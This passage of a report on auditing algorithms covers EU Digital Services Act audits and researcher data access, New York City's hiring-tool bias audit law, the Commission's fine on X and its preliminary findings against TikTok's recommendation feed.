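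The auditors also chose different ways to test compliance with the same duty. The DSA requires platforms to let users change how a recommender works. YouTube's auditor, EY, compared recommendations before and after someone changed the options, and concluded that the options had an influence, without saying how large it was. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find and change the options. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, tried to establish whether the options had worked throughout the year and said it could not get enough evidence.

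Solarova and colleagues point out that TikTok did worst where its auditor admitted that its tests were limited, while YouTube passed based on claims without supporting figures. A reader who compared only the verdicts might wrongly conclude that YouTube gave its users more control. But the published reports leave out confidential annexes, so the auditors may have had better evidence than they showed.

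KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% in the first round of audits to 6% in the second, which covered 23 services. For the rules on recommenders, it fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the rule, to zero. Platforms may have improved, but auditors may also have become easier to satisfy. KPMG, which conducts some of these audits, notes that the reports describe their testing methods inconsistently. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that some of the benchmarks in the first round came from the platforms.

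X's experience shows why the choice of auditor matters. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the first 19 audits of platforms' duty to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave any negative opinions on that duty. Among other things, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. X then hired another firm, BDO.

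BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to give an opinion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. BDO followed this advice when auditing X. The group reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. As a result, the public doesn't get the auditor's opinion on duties where there is already reason to suspect a problem.

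Of the 19 companies, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second round. A change is not proof of bad faith, and some EU rules for other kinds of audit require it. But if a platform can replace a critical auditor, other auditors have a reason to be lenient. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms or having the state fund the auditors, either of which would weaken that incentive.

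An auditor paid by the platform can still report against it. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that FTI also audits Pornhub, and has found it non-compliant on protecting minors for two years running. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument. FTI's first negative opinion had not persuaded Pornhub to change its policy, but the Commission later reached a similar view. In March 2026 it issued preliminary findings that Pornhub and three other pornography sites were failing to protect minors (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*).

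Researchers who run their own test accounts aren't paid by the platform, although they may prefer striking findings, which are easier to publish. Unlike DSA auditors, they can't examine the platform's complaint handling or internal risk reviews. The two kinds of audit would work better together. For example, a DSA auditor could use test accounts to check a platform's claim that turning off personalisation changes the feed.

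### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a much narrower audit. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and they must publish the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products.

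The main measure is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

An auditor can calculate this measure without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. But because the measure ignores job performance, it can't show whether the tool chose good workers. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. The law covers only race and gender. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

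Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Researchers who checked 267 employers found 14 reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit made public by early November 2024 and found 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains that the final law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Many employers also don't record applicants' race and gender, which the audit requires.

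The published audits may be a biased sample too. Most show ratios above the 0.8 threshold, but according to Consumer Reports, the researchers suspect that employers withhold bad results because publishing them could invite a discrimination lawsuit. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 60 pass. If 30 of the employers that pass and 2 of the 40 that fail publish their results, 30 of the 32 published audits (94%) will be favourable.

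The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer uses. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called that enforcement "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's agency had found one. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), says the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. A public list of employers that use such tools would make those cases easier to spot.

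### Why companies resist open audits

Companies have good reason to withhold some data from outsiders, because the records used to audit a feed can reveal a user's politics, health or sexuality. Auditors can often avoid exposing these details by using test accounts or totals for large groups. When they need individual records, they can analyse them on a secure system, as the EU's vetted researchers may have to.

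Companies also say their ranking methods are trade secrets. But the public can learn about a system's effects without seeing how it works. Bekavac and Mayer suggest measuring how the scores from X's ranking model change when posts differ only in whether the author is verified. X could publish the average change without revealing the model. Someone independent would have to supervise the test, or readers would be relying on X's word.

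The risk of gaming is a better reason for secrecy, because gaming can harm other users. If X published its exact rules for detecting spam, spammers would write posts that evade them. Bekavac and Mayer accept that some secrecy is necessary here, but the risk of gaming doesn't justify hiding whether paying customers get more reach. Partial secrecy doesn't prevent gaming either, since people already study X's public code for ways to spread their posts. X currently decides for itself what to leave out of that code, but a regulator could examine each omission and decide whether disclosure would do more harm than good.

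### What an audit report must contain

An audit report should show how the auditor reached the verdict, in enough detail for another party to repeat at least part of the test. Albert says readers of the first DSA audits found it hard to identify the methods and evidence behind them.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors adverts based on profiling. To test compliance, Solarova and colleagues propose creating accounts for people aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 with the same interests, running them for perhaps 20 days, and counting the adverts that match those interests. If the minors' accounts did not receive significantly fewer matching adverts than the adults' accounts, the auditor would conclude that the platform profiles minors.

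With only a few accounts, the difference would rarely be statistically significant, so this rule could condemn a platform that obeys the law. It would be better to compare minors who watch gaming videos with minors who watch beauty videos. If the first group sees significantly more gaming adverts, the platform is probably using their behaviour to choose adverts, although it might only be matching them to the video on screen. A reader could spot these problems only if the report contained:

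- the version of the system, the dates and the countries covered
- who chose and paid the auditor, and what access the company refused
- the exact measure and the threshold for passing, both fixed before the test
- how the auditor chose the accounts or cases, what each account did, and which results the auditor left out
- the counts and margins of error behind each verdict
- the auditor's code and an archived copy of the evidence, with private data available to a regulator.

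Audit reports already commonly include some of the details readers need to check them. FTI Consulting (2024) gives the start and end dates of its audit of X and describes what each member of the team did. Bekavac and Mayer link their claims about the code to particular lines in a permanently archived copy. YouTube's auditor, by contrast, wrote that the platform distinguished minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy". Readers could check that claim only if the auditor also reported how many users it tested, how it knew their real ages, and how many the platform misclassified.

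## Legal access to data held by the deployer

A deployer usually has much better records of its system than an outsider can build from test accounts or donated data. The outsider can see those records only if the deployer agrees or the law requires it, and she first has to know what to ask for.

| Data | A question that needs it |
|---|---|
| What the system showed or advised in each case | Do bad recommendations affect everyone a little or a few people a lot? |
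| Propensities, and the options the system passed over | How would a different ranking or cutoff have performed? |
| What the user or official then did | Did the recommendation change the decision? |
| Later outcomes | Was the recommendation right? |
| Results of the deployer's own experiments | What effects did the system cause? |
| Dates and contents of changes to the system | Which version produced these results? |

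Totals are a poor substitute for records of individual cases. Suppose 2% of the videos a platform shows are about extreme dieting, and a million users each watch 100 videos a day. The platform would report two million daily views of dieting videos whether every user saw two of them or 20,000 users saw nothing else.

If a platform's software picks items partly at random but doesn't log the probability of each pick (its propensity), an evaluator may be unable to reconstruct it. Decisions can also go unrecorded, as happened with Bristol's scores for children.

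The deployer's own experiments may already contain the comparison an evaluator wants. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes the case of Chase Nasca, who died by suicide at 16 in February 2022. His feed had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review, he was in a control group of about 10% of users, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose that group at random, comparing it with other users would show how well the changes worked, but researchers would need to know about the experiment to request its results.

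### Access under the Digital Services Act

The DSA, the EU law that makes platforms pay for yearly audits, also gives researchers a right to some of these data from the largest platforms and search engines. Article 40(12) covers data that are already public, such as posts and comments. A researcher applies directly to the platform, which may offer a searchable library or an API that lets her software collect posts automatically. Article 40(4) covers data that only the platform holds, which matter more for judging recommendations because public posts don't show who saw them.

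To receive non-public data, she must become a vetted researcher, which means that a national regulator has approved her for a particular project. Every EU country has such a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator. Its guidance, Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, lists seven things an applicant must show:

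- she belongs to a research organisation
- she is independent of commercial interests
- she has disclosed who funds the research
- she can keep the data secure and confidential
- she needs the data, for the period requested, and the request is proportionate
- the research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
- she will publish the results free of charge.

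Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), adopted that July, sets out the procedure:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal. She can apply to the coordinator in her own country, which makes an initial assessment, or go straight to the one that decides.
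2. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. The platform can ask the coordinator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information.
4. If the platform dislikes the coordinator's answer, it has five working days to ask for mediation, for which it must pay. The coordinator can decline to take part.
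5. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands, though the platform can still go to court.

Mediation must start within 20 working days of the platform's request and can last another 40. A dispute that used all these periods would take about seven months, not counting the time the coordinator needs to consider the platform's objections. Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* also requires platforms based there to hand over data once the regulator has issued a reasoned request.

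The delegated regulation's examples of data that researchers can request include individual histories of what users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, the results of A/B tests and logs of changes to moderation systems. Propensities are not on the list, but a researcher could ask for them as data about recommendations. If the platform never logged them, the law doesn't help, because the platform can object that they do not exist.

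The law also doesn't oblige a platform to run a new experiment for a researcher. Platforms usually lack data on how users slept, felt or voted, so the researcher would have to survey people and link their answers to the platform's logs. Article 40 does not apply to courts, banks, hospitals or police forces.

### The first applications

The portal opened on 28 October 2025. A team from two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data the same day, as two of its members describe in *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi). The team wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Some of the videos they requested were public but hard to collect because of faults in TikTok's API. They also requested non-public data, including videos that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing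 its rules.

The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The team had not proved their status as researchers, their independence, their data security or their need for the data and time frames requested, and had not explained well enough what they would publish. By elimination, they seem to have met only the criteria on funding and the purpose of the research.

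Some of these applications failed for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the project. All three applicants worked full time at universities, but their proof of this was not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the Dutch regulator gave only a non-binding opinion, and Irish law governed the whole procedure. They also applied before the Irish regulator published its guidance for applicants, which came out in the same month as the rejection.

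Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the application like a bid for research funding, but it was a legal request that somebody could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the beginning. This is sensible, but it favours universities that can spare such people. The team included a legal scholar, and two of its three members had taken part in a pilot of the scheme, so less experienced applicants will probably find the process even harder.

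By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms. A Commission official said that no researcher had obtained data yet but that regulators were getting closer to granting access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

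Four months later, coordinators had still approved none of the 49 applications, according to Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a set of notes on a mid-September talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. By then, the 80 working days had run out for all of them, so the coordinators must have rejected them, taken extra time or seen the applicants withdraw. Weller said that coordinators often go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they even consider approval.

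After almost a year, Article 40(4) had produced no datasets for evaluating a recommender. This slow start doesn't mean the scheme will fail. The data are sensitive, the first approvals will set precedents, and one Irish regulator has to handle most of the work.

### Asking for data that outsiders have never seen

An applicant must describe the data she wants, including their scope and format, and justify why she needs them, even though she has never seen them. She may therefore leave out records that matter, or ask for so much that the regulator finds the request disproportionate.

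Suppose a researcher asks for every video that a platform recommended to users aged 13 to 17. The platform might keep one log of the videos it placed in users' feeds and another of the videos they watched for at least three seconds. If it sends only the second log, she will not see which videos teenagers swiped away immediately, and she will overestimate how well the feed matches their wishes. She could have asked for both logs if she had known they existed.

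The delegated regulation tries to solve this by making each platform publish a data catalogue, which describes data that researchers can request and how the platform organises them. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can ask for data that it omits. Weller called the catalogues so far underdeveloped and "highly superficial". They are also supposed to concentrate on the risks that platforms have identified in their own assessments, so they may omit data on risks that the platforms have overlooked.

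The law does not define "data" either. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take advantage of this by interpreting the word narrowly to mean ready-made, anonymous totals. Such totals could not show whether the dieting videos reached everyone or only a few people.

Platforms must give approved researchers logs of changes and codebooks, which explain what each field in the data means, but these documents would be more useful before researchers apply. A coordinator could solve much of this problem by splitting the process into two steps. First, the platform would show applicants the codebook and some made-up records in the real format, which would reveal nothing about any user. Researchers would then write their full request.

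Later applicants should have an easier time, because coordinators must publish a summary of every reasoned request. Until a summary is available, researchers have to use other sources to work out what data platforms hold internally. Weller recommends the work of Jeff Allen at the Integrity Institute, who has mapped the kinds of data involved.

### The fine on X

National coordinators vet the researchers, but the Commission is responsible for making platforms comply. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2025) lists three breaches: X's paid checkmarks misled users, its public archive of adverts was unreliable, and its terms of service barred researchers from collecting public data themselves, for instance by using software to copy posts from the site (scraping).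 X's official route was also full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

The Commission gave X 90 working days to fix the problems with the archive and researchers' access. In July 2026, it approved X's plan to comply (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*).

X and Elon Musk have still asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the American government applied to support them. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice accuses the Commission of overreaching its jurisdiction and objects that it extended the case to Musk personally and to companies of his unrelated to X. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission says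 it has plenty of evidence and will defend the fine. The American arguments concern jurisdiction and liability, so the court could accept them without deciding whether X obstructed researchers.

The fine is also a limited precedent because it concerned only public data. The Commission has pursued the same duty with other platforms, accepting commitments from AliExpress and issuing preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025. It is still unknown how a platform would respond to an order for non-public data. As Peers notes, the EU's courts have not clarified whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the DSA, so a researcher may have to wait for the Commission to act.

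The list of covered platforms keeps growing. When the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026, it classified it as a search engine because it can search the web and the DSA has no category for large AI services. Researchers can now in principle request non-public data about ChatGPT. Protecting privacy will be harder than with a feed, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles in their own words.

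### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission can demand internal records without going through the vetting process, and its case against TikTok shows how a regulator can use them. On 6 November 2026, it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the DSA by drawing users into "rabbit holes", for example of videos about sadness or body image. Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform for recommending content based on engagement.

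Investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. They also studied some 20,000 videos, and specialists in psychology, psychiatry and system design helped them do it. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which might be harmful only when someone watches hundreds of them. According to Martin, TikTok's risk assessments had identified some of the problems, but the Commission found that the company had not analysed them properly.

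The Commission also judged that TikTok's remedies do not work. The feed still shows too much similar content despite TikTok's attempts to diversify it, refreshing it helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button loses its effect after a while. One reason, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), is that the algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to users' requests to see less of something.

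TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they distort how its platform works. It also says it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. The company can now inspect the evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Internal data and repeated tests are good evidence of whether the feed keeps showing similar videos after a user asks it to stop. An official said the investigators didn't need the exact algorithm for this, which makes sense because the question is what the feed does. It is harder to establish whether the repetition harms people. Psychologists can judge that a stream of dieting videos is dangerous for a vulnerable teenager, but they can't tell from the videos how she would have fared with a different feed. TikTok's control group might partly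 answer this.

To win its case, the Commission may not need to prove that TikTok's feed made a measurable number of people ill, because the DSA requires platforms to assess systemic risks diligently and take effective measures against them. The Commission's preliminary findings are that TikTok did neither adequately.

The Commission's proposed remedy also needs testing. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to rely more on what users explicitly ask for. In the Twitter study described earlier, ranking by stated preference reduced anger but also filtered out opposing political views. A teenager with an eating disorder might ask for more dieting videos. The Commission wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, and one such test could be a randomised trial comparing the proposed feed with the current one.

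For now, outsiders can't check the Commission's work because officials keep their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. That is a reasonable precaution during an investigation, but the public then has to trust the regulator much as it has to trust a platform's auditor. The Commission could publish the results and sample sizes of each test while keeping secret how it disguises its accounts.

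### Other routes to the same records

Evaluators have several other ways to obtain a deployer's data, including from the banks, insurers and public bodies that Article 40 does not cover.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Non-public data from the largest platforms | No approvals by mid-September 2026 |
| Supervision or investigation | Regulators | Internal documents, data and interviews with staff | The public may see only the conclusions |
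| Court disclosure | Parties to a lawsuit | Documents relevant to the claim | The judge may leave out data and code |
| Public-records request | Usually anyone | Records that a public body kept | Private companies are mostly exempt |
| Voluntary partnership | Researchers the company accepts | Data and new experiments | The company sets the terms |

Supervision is the best legal route to data when the requester doesn't know what the deployer holds. An examiner inspecting a bank can ask staff what records exist, look at a few and then ask for more, so she doesn't have to name every dataset in advance. But bank supervisors usually keep their findings confidential, so refused applicants and researchers learn little from them.

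Courts can order private companies anywhere to disclose records, but only if someone has a claim to bring. In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs won documents about nH Predict but not its data, so they won't be able to use what they receive under the order to calculate how often the program was wrong. Journalists used public-records law to get the performance scores of Avon and Somerset Police's models, but they got no record of how staff had used the models.

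A partnership can provide a new experiment, which none of the legal routes can. In 2020, Meta changed thousands of volunteers' feeds for academic research, and no researcher could have ordered it to. But a company can also decide not to run another experiment.

Voluntary access has become scarcer. X withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to track public posts, in 2024. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, argues that Britain needs independent evidence more than ever as governments intervene to protect children online. She works for a publicly funded taskforce on data access, so she is not a neutral observer. Meta has agreed to default time limits for American teenagers in a legal settlement that still needs court approval, and the British government expects similar protections in Britain.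 Someone outside Meta should be able to check whether such protections work. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a scheme for research on online safety, but researchers can't use it until ministers make the detailed rules.

In 2021 and again in 2023, US senators proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a scheme much like Article 40(4). Congress passed neither version. Americans have therefore relied mostly on lawsuits, records requests, leaks and companies' goodwill. Vetted researchers don't have to be based in the EU, so American academics can also apply for data under the DSA, but they have to study risks in the EU.

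### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Privacy is the strongest objection to sharing individual records, and removing a user's name may not hide her identity. A friend who can name five unusual videos she watched last week could probably pick her record out of millions.

A secure data room reduces this risk by keeping the raw records on a computer system that the platform or a third party controls. Researchers analyse the data there. Under the delegated regulation, the coordinator decides whether a project needs a data room. If it does, the operator must give each researcher an individual login, keep a log of who accessed what, and provide enough computing power for the research. A third party is the better operator, because a platform that runs the system might be able to watch the researchers who are investigating the platform.

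Secure access makes the findings harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that researchers would not be able to share their data with journal reviewers. A coordinator could approve a second team to rerun the analysis on the same system, which would protect users while still catching mistakes.

Platforms have argued that researchers can't be trusted with sensitive data. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell data. This is a good answer for public posts, which X sells access to, but a weaker one for private viewing histories.

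A platform can also object that sharing the data would endanger its security, but it must support this with evidence. The coordinator then considers how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether a secure data room would prevent it.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse, because the delegated regulation treats commercial concerns as grounds for changing how researchers get access, not for automatically denying it. Researchers can also do many evaluations without the secrets, just as the Commission's investigators examined TikTok without its exact algorithm.
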